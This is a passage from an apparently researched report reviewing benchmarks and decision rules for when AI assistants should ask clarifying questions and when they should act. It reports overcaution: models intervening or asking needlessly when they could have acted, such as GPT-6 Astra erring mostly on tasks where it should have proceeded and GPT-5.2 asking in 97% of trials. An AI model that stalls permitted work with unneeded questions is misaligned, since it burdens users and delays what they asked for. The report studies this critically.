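| Resident 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Resident 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Resident 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Resident 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Worst rank | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third. Suppose the assistant does not know whether resident 1 prefers apartment 1 or apartment 3. If those two swap places in her ranking, apartment 1's worst rank is still third, and every other apartment's worst rank is still fourth. Apartment 1 wins either way, so the assistant should choose it without asking.

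Now suppose the assistant does not know whether she prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2. If those two swap places in her ranking, the worst rank of apartment 1 becomes 4 and the worst rank of apartment 2 becomes 3, so apartment 2 becomes the right choice. No apartment is right in both cases, so the assistant has to ask. In each task the assistant lacks one comparison by the same resident, but only the comparison between apartments 1 and 2 affects the choice.

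Resident 1 is not indifferent in either task, because under the instructions an unknown order is missing information, not a tie. She has a preference between apartments 1 and 3, but learning it could not change the result, so the value of information is zero. An indifferent user would also satisfy the rule, since every option would be acceptable to her, but neither task includes one.

The rule also doesn't depend on probabilities. The assistant has to ask even if resident 1 is 99% likely to prefer apartment 1 to apartment 2. An assistant that weighed the value of the answer against the burden of asking would usually just choose apartment 1.

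Li and colleagues built two more pairs from each set of rankings. In one pair, the group has not decided how to combine its preferences. Apartment 4 has the lowest rank total and the most first places, so the assistant can act if the group is considering only those two methods. If the group might also use the worst-rank method, apartment 1 could win, and the assistant has to ask which to use. The other pair adds limits on rent and commuting time. Either one apartment meets both limits or none does, and if none does, the assistant should propose relaxing one limit.

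### Asking when action was already justified

The full test has 4,320 prompts, in 720 groups of six. Besides apartments, the tasks involve scheduling meetings, dividing objects among people and pairing members of two groups. In half of the tasks the assistant should act, and in the other half it should ask a question or propose a change to the request. A program solved every task exactly, so the answer key does not depend on anyone's opinion of what is ambiguous.

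| Model | Correct decisions | Pairs with both decisions correct | Errors where it should have acted (of 2,160) | Errors where it should have intervened (of 2,160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 303 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 244 | 123 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% | 468 | 83 |

All three models made most of their errors on tasks where they should have gone ahead without intervening. GPT-6 Astra made 303 of its 321 errors on these tasks. It almost never missed a necessary intervention, but it intervened needlessly in about one in seven of these tasks.

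Only 49 of those 303 errors came from tasks with a missing preference. Another 123 came from tasks where the method of combining preferences was open, and 131 from requests that the assistant could have met as they stood. On preferences alone, GPT-6 Astra was wrong in 49 of the 720 tasks where it should have acted and in 16 of the 720 where it should have asked, so it leaned only slightly towards asking.

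Some errors may also come from difficult arithmetic. GPT-6 Astra made 201 of its 321 errors when dividing objects among people, a task that requires searching through many possible assignments. It was right 98% of the time on apartments and meetings. A model that fails to find an acceptable option may wrongly conclude that none exists, and asking a question is sensible given that conclusion.

A smaller test removed this difficulty by listing the acceptable options for every possible case, so the model only had to look for one that appeared on every list. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 451 of 480 tasks correctly. All 29 errors came from one group of 30 tasks, in which several options appeared on every list. Any of those options would have been correct, but Claude Sonnet 5 asked which one the user preferred. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, made no errors on the same tasks.

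These 30 tasks are the closest that Li and colleagues come to testing indifference. Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors on the other tasks with a shared option, which were built around a single such option. Having several good options seems to have prompted the model to ask, much as an assistant might ask the office worker to choose between two floors that suit her equally well. The evidence comes from one model on one set of abstract tasks, so it supports running a larger test more than it supports a conclusion about assistants in general.

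### How the required answer changed the decision

Li and colleagues also gave the models 2,160 of the tasks with three sets of instructions for the answer, keeping the facts of each task the same. The original instructions named the parts of the answer but were vague about what belonged in them. The second set specified the content of each part. For example, a question about preferences had to name one person and the two options that person should compare. The third set also required evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference.

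| Pairs with both decisions correct | Original | Explicit | Explicit with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.1% | 81.7% | 88.7% |

Formatting mistakes cannot explain these gains, because the scores count only whether the model decided to act or intervene. All of GPT-6 Astra's answers were readable under every version. The evidence probably helps because writing down the best option for each possible preference is most of the shared-action check.

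The effect was larger on a separate set of 540 pairs, in which the two tasks also matched on features that might give the answer away, such as the number of acceptable options. GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right in 44% of the pairs about preferences with the original instructions and in 98% with the explicit ones.

Other changes to the instructions had less effect. A reminder that the model could ask questions or relax limits made little difference once the answer format was explicit. Having the model choose among four complete answers helped GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro but made Claude Sonnet 5 intervene needlessly almost twice as often. Two of the four answers were always interventions, so the list itself may have made intervening seem necessary.

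When a question was necessary, GPT-6 Astra used the reply well. It completed 99% of 540 tasks that required an intervention, nearly as many as when it received the missing information without asking. Its main weakness in this benchmark was therefore deciding whether to ask.

### Deleting details from real work

Pu and colleagues test agents on office and programming work, whereas the tasks above are puzzles with every fact laid out. Their method, LHAW, takes complete tasks from three existing benchmarks and deletes one or two details from each task. In one original task, the agent must give the header cells of a spreadsheet a sky-blue background (#87CEEB) and centre the text. In the shortened version, the agent must still change the background but isn't given a colour.

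A language model uses the priority formula described earlier to propose which details to delete. Pu and colleagues then run agents several times on each shortened task and classify the task by the results, rather than by the model's prediction of what will happen.

| Class | Results of the trials | Tasks in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every trial fails | 121 |
| Divergent | At least one trial succeeds, but they end differently | 94 |
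| Benign | Every trial succeeds and ends the same way | 70 |

Deleting a detail sometimes just creates a different task. For example, "Find all users" is a complete request, even if the original specified users between 18 and 34. When every trial of a task failed in the same way, Pu and colleagues had another model check for this problem, and they removed the tasks it identified.

"Benign" means that agents can reliably infer the missing detail, not that the user does not mind how they fill the gap. An agent that finds only one attendance file in a folder does not need to be told its name, but the user would care a great deal if it used the wrong file. In this report's terms, the file name is a guessable detail. Details to which the user is indifferent are unlikely to enter the benchmark, because the scoring instructions give a criticality of 0 to a detail whose loss makes only a "cosmetic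 difference", and the selection favours details with a high priority.

The classes predicted when asking would help. In MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that use many online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 14% of the outcome-critical tasks without help and 70% when it could question a simulated user. On benign tasks, its completion rate rose only from 90% to 100%. GPT-5.2's rate on benign tasks fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, a difference of only two tasks out of 20.

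In one comparison, Gemini 3 Flash completed 30% of tasks when a detail was deleted, but 19% when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording leads agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a deletion can make the gap easier to notice.

### What each question gained

Pu and colleagues also measured how much each question helped by dividing the rise in the success rate, in percentage points, by the total number of questions the agent asked. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points from 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question.

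| Model | Trials with a question (MCP-Atlas) | Gain per question: MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany (office work) | SWE-Bench Pro (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0.15 | 0.08 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but it asked more than twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model that reviewed the conversations found too many questions in 38% of the trials where GPT-5.2 asked a question, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It found too few questions in 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's trials and 21% of GPT-5.2's.

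A high gain per question does not necessarily mean that a model asks the right number of questions. An agent that asks only the most useful question will have a better average than one that also asks a second, slightly less useful one, even if both were worth asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials and gained 22 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing. Small numbers make some of the ratios unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.24 comes from a gain of 4.8 points, about four tasks out of 85. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for the user's time, so the ratio cannot show when an agent should have stopped asking.

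They did test whether an agent asks less when questions would bother the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions across 300 trials when its instructions described a supervisor waiting to help, but only 124 when they described a busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details. It also asked less when the missing detail was guessable. It averaged 0.99 questions per trial on outcome-critical tasks with the supervisor and 0.22 on benign tasks with the executive. This is good evidence that the model could take account of both the user's time and the need for an answer. But asking fewer questions also reduced its gain in partial credit, which was 17 points with the executive and 26 with the supervisor.

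LHAW encouraged agents to ask questions from the start, warning them that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would check for exact answers. The agents therefore probably asked more often than they would in ordinary use. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

### Wrong assumptions against irrelevant questions

Dutta and colleagues score both kinds of mistake in the same conversation. They define each simulated user by a *preference set*, the shortest list of preferences that leaves only the intended answer. For instance, a request about the performance of senior employees leaves open how to measure performance, what counts as senior (age, rank or length of service) and where to set the cutoff. One user's set would settle all three, so a question about the order of the names would be irrelevant.

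The requests come from AmbigQA and two benchmarks about database queries and charts. Dutta and colleagues test each request once for every interpretation in the data, which gives 8,589 conversations. The assistant has up to ten turns, and on each it can answer or ask a question. If an answer violates a preference that the assistant did not ask about, the user corrects it and the error counts as a wrong assumption.

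An irrelevant question counts for less early in the conversation, when the assistant knows little about what the user wants. Its weight is

1 / I^(1 − r/n),

where I is the number of possible interpretations, n is the number of preferences in the user's set, and r is how many of them the assistant already has right or has learned from the user. With four interpretations and two preferences, an irrelevant question counts as 1/4 at the start, 1/2 once one preference is settled, and 1 once both are.

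Without special instructions, the models mostly answered straight away. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made about one wrong assumption per conversation and asked almost no irrelevant questions. Dutta and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions. The table shows the averages per conversation for AmbigQA.

| Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Repeated questions | Conversations with none of these |
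|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 32% |
| Always clarify, never assume | 0.28 | 0.91 | 1.83 | 25% |
| Refined rules | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 39% |

Telling the model to always clarify removed 0.53 wrong assumptions per conversation but added 2.60 irrelevant or repeated questions, about five for each wrong assumption avoided. The refined rules removed 0.13 wrong assumptions and added 0.12 needless questions, about one for each wrong assumption avoided. The better set of instructions depends on how much worse a wrong assumption is than a needless question. If it is twice as bad, only the refined rules are worth using.

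The number of needless questions added per wrong assumption avoided also depends on the task. With constant clarification, it was again nearly five for database queries but fewer than two for charts, perhaps because there is less to ask about a chart. These figures understate the burden because the weights reduce the count of irrelevant questions and the calculation leaves out the time users spend on useful ones.

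A coding assistant produced the refined rules by reviewing 600 conversations for recurring mistakes. Under these rules, the model should ask about all real ambiguities at once, accept each reply as final, follow well-established conventions without asking, and not assume that the best-known interpretation is the intended one. On all three benchmarks, the rules raised the share of conversations with none of the three mistakes, but the highest share was only 45%. Two other methods, one of which has the model ask when the entropy of the possible interpretations exceeds a threshold, changed the results much less.

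The refined rules also state that the requests are ambiguous. Every request in the test is ambiguous, so the gains do not show that the model would refrain from asking questions about a complete request.

### Who decides what matters

GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 97% of trials on MCP-Atlas, while GPT-5.4 asked in fewer than one in five of its deep research tasks, even when most of the important details were missing. The tasks explain part of the difference, but the instructions also differed. Models rarely asked when their instructions told them to answer or did not mention missing information. They asked too much in several of the tests that listed asking as an option or warned that something might be missing. A model's rate of asking in a benchmark therefore doesn't reliably show whether it asks too much or too little in general.

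The mix of tasks also affects how many of a model's questions are needless. In the test by Li and colleagues, half of the tasks with a missing preference require a question. Suppose that only one in twenty real requests does, and that GPT-6 Astra keeps the same error rates. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask about 49 useful questions and 65 needless ones. A model that looks well balanced in the benchmark would then seem to its users to ask too many questions.

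Dutta and colleagues give every interpretation of a request the same weight in their test. If 99 people in 100 who ask about a singer mean the famous one, the test still includes one conversation about the famous singer and one about the obscure singer. An assistant that assumes the user means the famous singer is wrong in half the conversations but would disappoint only one real user in 100. The test therefore makes assumptions look riskier, and questions more useful, than they often are.

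Benchmark designers also decide which details matter. Li and colleagues give every resident a strict ranking of apartments, so no resident is indifferent between two. In LHAW, a detail matters if agents fail the original benchmark's checks without it. If those checks require the color #87CEEB, an agent that chooses a slightly different blue fails, although the person who wanted the spreadsheet might be just as happy with that shade.

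Dutta and colleagues come closest to representing indifference, because their users accept any reasonable assumption about a detail outside the preference set. They acknowledge that such a set is harder to build for a naturally occurring request, which may have a great many interpretations, and that choosing which to include is partly subjective. None of these three answer keys comes from real users who said which details mattered to them.

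## Experiments comparing rules for when to ask

A benchmark score depends both on what a model can do and on how it decides when to ask. Researchers can study the decision separately by keeping the model's weights fixed and changing only the procedure around it. Many of these procedures measure only how much the model's guesses vary, not the chance that the choice matters to the user.

### Confidence thresholds

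The simplest procedure is to keep asking the user questions until the model's confidence in its best option passes a threshold, such as 90%. Developers can get this confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, or by prompting it for a number.

The result depends on whether the model estimates what the user will choose or what she will be content with. If the prompt asks how likely the office worker is to choose the second floor, the answer is about 50%, because she has booked each floor half of the time, and the assistant will ask her. If the prompt asks how likely she is to be content with the second floor, the answer should be close to 100%, and the assistant will book it. For the equipment, which she does care about, both numbers are about 50%. A confidence threshold can therefore separate the floor from the equipment only if the model estimates how likely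 she is to be content.

Even then, no single threshold suits every task. In the earlier example with options A and B, the assistant should ask when p, the chance that the user cares, is above 2c. The chance that she is content with A is 1 − p/2, so the same rule is to ask when confidence is below 1 − c. If a right result is worth s instead of 1, the threshold becomes

1 − c/s.

With c = 0.05, that is 95% when s = 1 and 99.5% when s = 10.

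In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues show how a rule that stops asking at 90% confidence performs in two guessing games where each question costs 0.05. In the first game, naming the right animal is worth 1. The model had the right animal, an alpaca, after eight questions, but it was only 55% confident and went on to ask seventeen. A rule based on the value of information stopped after eight. In the second game, a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10. Under the 90% rule, the model reached the threshold after nine questions and stopped with the wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. Under the value-of-information rule, it asked thirteen questions and settled on constipation.

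Developers can tune the threshold, but they have to retune it whenever the task or the penalty for asking a question changes. In a shopping task with GPT-4.1, the best of three thresholds was 90% when the penalty was 0.01 per question and 70% when it was 0.05.

### INTENT-SIM: the spread of simulated replies

A model may be unsure of its answer because it doesn't know a fact or because it doesn't know what the user means. Asking the user usually helps only in the second case, so Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, measure uncertainty about the user's intent separately. Their method, INTENT-SIM, has four steps.

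1. The model writes the clarifying question it would ask.
2. It plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness in each reply.
3. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, groups the replies that mean the same.
4. The share of replies in each group becomes the probability of that intent, and the entropy of these probabilities is the request's score.

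For example, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. The model would ask whether the user means awards won or nominations. 80% of the simulated replies are "awards won" and 20% are "nominations", which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

INTENT-SIM has a budget for how often it may ask. With a budget of 10%, it asks about the 10% of requests with the highest entropy. Zhang and Choi use a budget instead of a fixed entropy threshold because, they argue, the right rate of asking depends on the stakes and on the user's patience.

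INTENT-SIM was tested on AmbigQA questions, English sentences with two possible French translations, and pairs of sentences where the model had to judge whether one followed from the other. Clarifying a random 10% of requests would give roughly 10% of the improvement from clarifying all of them. Using INTENT-SIM to choose the 10% gave between 6% and 24% of that improvement across six combinations of task and model, and beat random selection in five. Its ranking was weak overall. Given one request that clarification improved and one that it did not, INTENT-SIM scored the first higher between 50% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were GPT-3 and two versions of LLaMA-2, all long out of date.

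A simpler method, *semantic entropy*, did nearly as well. It samples several answers to the original request and measures how much they vary, without simulating a user. With a 10% budget, INTENT-SIM did better than semantic entropy in four of the six combinations, equally well in one and worse in one.

INTENT-SIM has a more basic problem with users who don't mind. Like other entropy measures, it gives the same score to an even split between two floors as to an even split between a screen and a whiteboard. It also treats the reply "either" as a third competing intent, so replies that should make a question less urgent can raise its rank. If all ten simulated office workers say "either", the entropy is zero and the system correctly does not ask. But if five say "either", three say "second" and two say "fourth", the entropy rises to 1.49 bits.

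The same ten replies contain enough information for a better rule. Booking the second floor would satisfy eight of those ten users, but if ten users split evenly over the equipment, booking a room with a screen would satisfy only five. To use this difference, a system has to score the options against each possible intent.

### Calculating the net value of a question

Dong and colleagues have the model do this scoring with the value-of-information formula. Before each possible question, the agent goes through the following steps.

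1. The model assigns a probability to each item on a list of things the user might want. The agent finds the action with the best expected result, which gives the value of acting now.
2. The model proposes a few questions with a limited set of replies, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, the model predicts how a user who wanted each item would reply. Together with the probabilities from the first step, this gives the chance of each reply.
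4. The agent adds each possible reply to the conversation in turn, and the model estimates the probabilities again. The agent finds the best action for each reply and averages the results.
5. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

They tested this on four tasks.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Worth of the result |
|---|---|---|
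| Animal guessing | Identify one of 100 animals | 1 if right |
| Medical diagnosis | Identify one of 15 conditions | 10 if right |
| Flight recommendation | Choose one of three flights, after seeing five earlier choices by the user | Depends on the user's hidden preferences |
| Online shopping | Buy a product from a request with details removed | 0 to 1, by closeness to the original product |

Dong and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and using a confidence threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold. Their own method, which they did not tune, matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

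That count includes some near ties. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 on the two guessing games combined, while asking up to twenty questions every time scored 14.40. The largest reported lead was 1.36 points, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05. This lead is modest, since the combined score works out as ten animal games plus one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20. In a second table for the same model, games and penalty, the method scored 4.05 and the best alternative 3.79, a lead of 0.26.

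The method did clearly worse than never asking when the penalty for each question was high. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities would do at least as well on average as one that never asks, because it would ask only when it expected to gain. The model must therefore have overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses.

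Three of the tasks cannot test indifference. An answer that names an animal or a disease is either right or wrong, and the shopping score compares each purchase with one target product, even if a real shopper would have been happy with another colour.

The flight task does include indifference. For each feature of a flight, such as the price or the number of stops, the model estimates the probabilities that the user prefers a lower value, prefers a higher value, or doesn't care ("none"). If the model gives "none" 90% for the number of stops, a question about stops can rarely improve the choice of flight, so its value will be low. With GPT-4.1, the method achieved an average reward of 0.36 after an average of 1.5 questions, the same reward as asking four questions every time. This is encouraging, but Dong and colleagues do not report how often the model was right about "none".

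### REVOIR: including corrections after acting

In the flight task, the conversation ends when the agent chooses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user reply "no, the other one". Their method, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an *assistance game*, a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. The user and the assistant receive the same reward, which is how well the result suits the user minus the burden the conversation puts on her. Only the user knows what would suit her, so the assistant has to learn it from what she writes.

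REVOIR keeps a short list of guesses about the user's intent. On question-answering tasks, a language model writes five guesses and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. Each guess's weight is its rating divided by the sum of all five ratings.

To value asking, the model writes five candidate questions and predicts the reply under each guess. It then updates the weights, drafts an answer for each case and scores the drafts. To value acting, it drafts an answer straight away and scores it against every guess. If the user can correct the assistant, REVOIR estimates the value of acting as

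S + (1 − w)(S′ − k),

where S is the expected score of the draft, w is the weight of the likeliest guess, S′ is the expected score after a correction and k is the burden of making one. REVOIR asks only if the best question has a higher value than acting.

The term 1 − w stands for the chance of a correction, but it measures only how spread out the guesses are. If all five guesses have equal weight and the draft suits every one of them, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction at 80%, although nobody would make one. This error happens to raise the value of acting, so the assistant still makes the right decision.

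The scores S and S′ measure what matters to the user, because a question adds nothing to them if one answer suits every guess. The instructions for writing guesses also require each guess to lead to a different answer, so REVOIR ignores distinctions that would not change the result. However, the instructions do not suggest including a user who would accept any of the answers.

### REVOIR on ambiguous questions

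CondAmbigQA contains 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several conditions that specify its meaning. A simulated user has one condition in mind, and a language model grades the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. *ReAct* is a common prompting method in which the model writes a thought before each action. The information-gain version of REVOIR uses the same guesses and penalties, but is designed to reduce uncertainty rather than improve the answer. "Short" means that messages are penalized only beyond 100 words from the assistant and 50 from the user, and "long" raises these limits to 250 and 125.

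| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions + corrections, when allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.54 |
| Information gain (long) | 6.9 | 0.52 | 6.8 + 1.3 | 0.57 |
| REVOIR (short) | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR (long) | 4.4 | 0.55 | 2.2 + 1.3 | 0.57 |

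The scores are close, so REVOIR's main advantage is that it needs fewer questions. The comparison with information gain is the most informative because the two methods differ only in their aim. When the user could correct mistakes, REVOIR with the long allowance halved its questions, and the total including corrections fell from 4.4 to 3.5. The information-gain version asked almost as many questions as before, so its total rose. Being able to correct mistakes makes a question less valuable without making the guesses less varied, and only REVOIR took account of this.

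More computation without such a rule did not reliably help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and irregularly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer, not into checking whether a question would help. The models tested were mostly small and inexpensive, so the pattern may not hold for the largest ones.

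Hedging did surprisingly well with one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Answering directly with some reasoning outscored every method that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the model listed the actors from the 1947 film and several later versions. The grading did not penalise length, so a long list did not lower the score.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested users who sometimes gave dismissive replies, such as "Just go with your best guess" or "Not sure, whatever you think is right". When 20% of replies were dismissive, REVOIR still had the highest or nearly the highest score. But the test treats these replies as inattention, and the correct answer still depends on the hidden condition. A real user who writes "whatever you think is right" may mean that she doesn't mind, in which case the assistant should stop asking.

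### REVOIR in the kitchen

In ADAPT, a simulated robot makes breakfast for one of 16 people, each with a hidden list of preferences such as "use non-dairy milk". The robot's score is the share of these preferences it satisfies. Details outside the list do not affect the score, so the person is in effect indifferent to them. When the simulated person is flexible about a detail, they pick an option but also tell the robot which others would be fine.

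Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried two ways of representing what the robot believes. One keeps six complete profiles of what the person might want. The other lists 16 separate statements, such as "prefers butter over oil", and gives each a probability p that the person holds that preference. For a given breakfast plan, the expected score is then

(sum of p for preferences the plan satisfies) / (sum of p for preferences it satisfies or violates).

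Suppose the robot is 90% sure that someone prefers butter to oil and 10% sure that they take milk in coffee. A plan with butter and black coffee has an expected score of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. Leaving out the milk barely lowers the score because the person probably doesn't have that preference. Weighting preferences by their probability in this way is very close to estimating the chance that a choice matters. But a low probability for "prefers butter over oil" fits both someone who doesn't mind and someone who prefers oil. The robot can distinguish them only if it also tracks "prefers oil over butter".

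The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B. The first figure in each cell is for people whose profiles were available for training or as examples, and the second is for new people.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28% / 29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36% / 37% | 2.3 / 2.4 |
| Trained policy (Reflection-DPO) | 44% / 43% | 9.8 / 9.5 |
| Always ask | 52% / 51% | 22.2 / 22.4 |
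| REVOIR, complete profiles, no examples | 35% / 33% | 2.3 / 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 52% / 50% | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 59% / 56% | 2.1 / 2.0 |
| Robot knows every preference | 66% / 66% | 0 |

With examples of other people's profiles, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the trained policy. It also asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Without examples, the version with complete profiles did no better than ReAct, although it used the same value-of-information calculation. Most of that gain therefore came from tracking each preference separately.

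Better guesses probably also help explain why the robot did better with two questions than with twenty-two, since it uses its list of likely preferences to plan the breakfast as well as to choose questions. It stopped after two because the model estimated that no single further answer would improve the plan. That estimate was apparently wrong, because the penalty per question was only 0.0005, and a robot that still violates two preferences in five should nearly always find another question worth asking.

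### Asking the user or looking it up

An agent that can search a database can sometimes look up a missing detail instead of asking the user. *Uncertainty routing* means deciding whether to act, ask the user or look something up. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* examined 19,022 points in customer-service conversations where an agent lacked information. In 89% of them, the agent could check the missing information, calculate it or find it in the conversation, and in 11% only the user could supply it. In 645 cases, the agent asked the user for a detail it could have looked up.

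The system in that paper, PROUR, samples five interpretations of what the user wants and several possible next actions. It then estimates how likely each action is under each interpretation. It calculates two numbers:

- user-side uncertainty = entropy of the averaged action probabilities − average entropy within each interpretation
- world-side uncertainty = average entropy within each interpretation

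If user-side uncertainty is above 0.25, the system asks the user. Otherwise, if world-side uncertainty is above 0.20, it looks something up. If neither is above its threshold, it acts. For example, if "later flight" could mean that evening or the next day, these interpretations lead to different bookings, so user-side uncertainty is high. If every interpretation leads to the same flight but the fare rules are unclear, only world-side uncertainty is high.

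The tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

| Version | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Can only look things up | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Can only ask the user | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Model chooses between them from a prompt | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 28.2% | 21.3 |

Choosing between the two sources clearly beats the agent alone, but it beats a simple prompt by only about four of the 115 shop tasks and less than one of the 50 airline tasks. Part of the gain over the agent alone comes from training the small model that writes the questions. When an untrained 8-billion-parameter model wrote them, the agent completed 24.1% of tasks.

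PROUR mishandles a user who doesn't mind in two ways. Suppose its five interpretations of the office worker's request are split between "a room on the second floor" and "a room on the fourth floor". These lead to different bookings, so user-side uncertainty is high and the system asks her, just as it would about the equipment. If all five interpretations are instead "a room on either floor", they agree, so user-side uncertainty is zero. But each makes the two bookings equally likely, so world-side uncertainty is high, and the system starts looking for a fact to settle the choice, although none exists. Neither measure gives PROUR a reason to simply pick a room, even when its interpretations correctly reflect her indifference.

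The labels used to set the thresholds have the same weakness. The labelling instructions put a user who says "I don't care" in the same class as one who has yet to choose, and the agent should ask users in that class. They also make a question unnecessary once a user has stated a preference, so a careful labeller could reasonably classify "I don't care" either way. Relabelling a few decisions would probably change little, because the labels cover only 240 decisions and are used only to choose two thresholds. PROUR would need a third quantity, the loss to the user if the agent picks wrongly.

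### Clarified questions and signals inside the model

Other researchers look for ambiguity by rewriting the request. If several clearer versions of a question lead to different answers, the original was probably underspecified. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) generates such versions for 2,002 AmbigQA questions. It counts a question as underspecified if at least one annotator found more than one question-answer pair in it. For a second set, it takes short passages and removes the sentences that contain the answer. A model then lists up to four kinds of missing fact that could complete the passage, with a probability for each.

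Ambiguity of this kind also depends on what the model knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) points out that most research ignores the responding model's knowledge. A model that has information about only one film called *Annie* has nothing to choose between when someone asks who played Annie. APA, an earlier method the paper describes, accounts for this by having the model clarify the question on its own and measuring how far its uncertainty about each next word falls.

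These methods can show that the answer depends on the interpretation, but they do not estimate whether the user cares which answer she gets. The office worker's request has at least two clear versions, "book a room on the second floor" and "book a room on the fourth floor", which lead to different bookings.

A model's internal activity might show more about whether a question is ambiguous than its answers do. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) uses a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to find small groups of neurons that respond to ambiguous questions. It then alters their activity to test whether the model behaves differently. Such a signal could help with the gap Su and Cardie found between labelling a question as ambiguous and asking about it.

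Such signals are easy to misread. *FinInteract* (2026) compares the internal activity of four open models on ambiguous financial questions with their activity on the same questions with clarifying context added. The paper acknowledges that the clarified questions are longer and use different words, so the difference may partly reflect the added text. Knowing when to ask also helps little if the model can't use the reply. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o's score fell from 12.1 to 4.6 when it could question the user as well as search, while GPT-5's rose from 6.4 to 20.2.

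A probe also cannot detect a preference that never reached the model. If two people type the same request with the same history, and only one of them cares about the floor, the model's internal activity is the same for both. At most, a probe could recover the share of people typing that request who care, which is the p that an assistant needs. To train a probe to estimate p, researchers would need requests whose senders had said whether each detail mattered to them.

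## Training experiments: rewarding useful questions

The rules in the previous section leave the model unchanged and add calculations around it, often with many extra model calls for each question. Training can instead teach the model to ask questions. It can also teach the model not to ask, and two papers from 2024 argued that ordinary training had done so.

### Why rating one reply discourages questions

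Suppose a rater compares two replies to a request for a meeting room. In one, the assistant books a room with a screen, and in the other it asks, "Do you need a screen or a whiteboard?" The booking looks finished, but the question helps only after the user answers, and the rater never sees that turn.

In the earlier example with options A and B, picking is worth 1 − p/2 and asking is worth 1 − c, where p is the chance that the user cares and c is the value lost by asking. A rater who scores only the immediate reply may give the question close to 0 because it contains no booking. Picking then scores higher even at p = 1, when it is right only half the time. If she could see how both conversations end, she would favour the question whenever p > 2c, consistent with decision theory.

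In "On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots" (2024), Christine Herlihy and colleagues noticed that chatbots used for recommendations responded to underspecified requests by making wrong assumptions, hedging at length or refusing to answer. They called these tendencies *conversational priors* and suggested that they came from annotators who rate single turns, and whose preferences may differ from those of real users. To correct the tendencies, they added learned control messages to the model's prompt without changing its weights.

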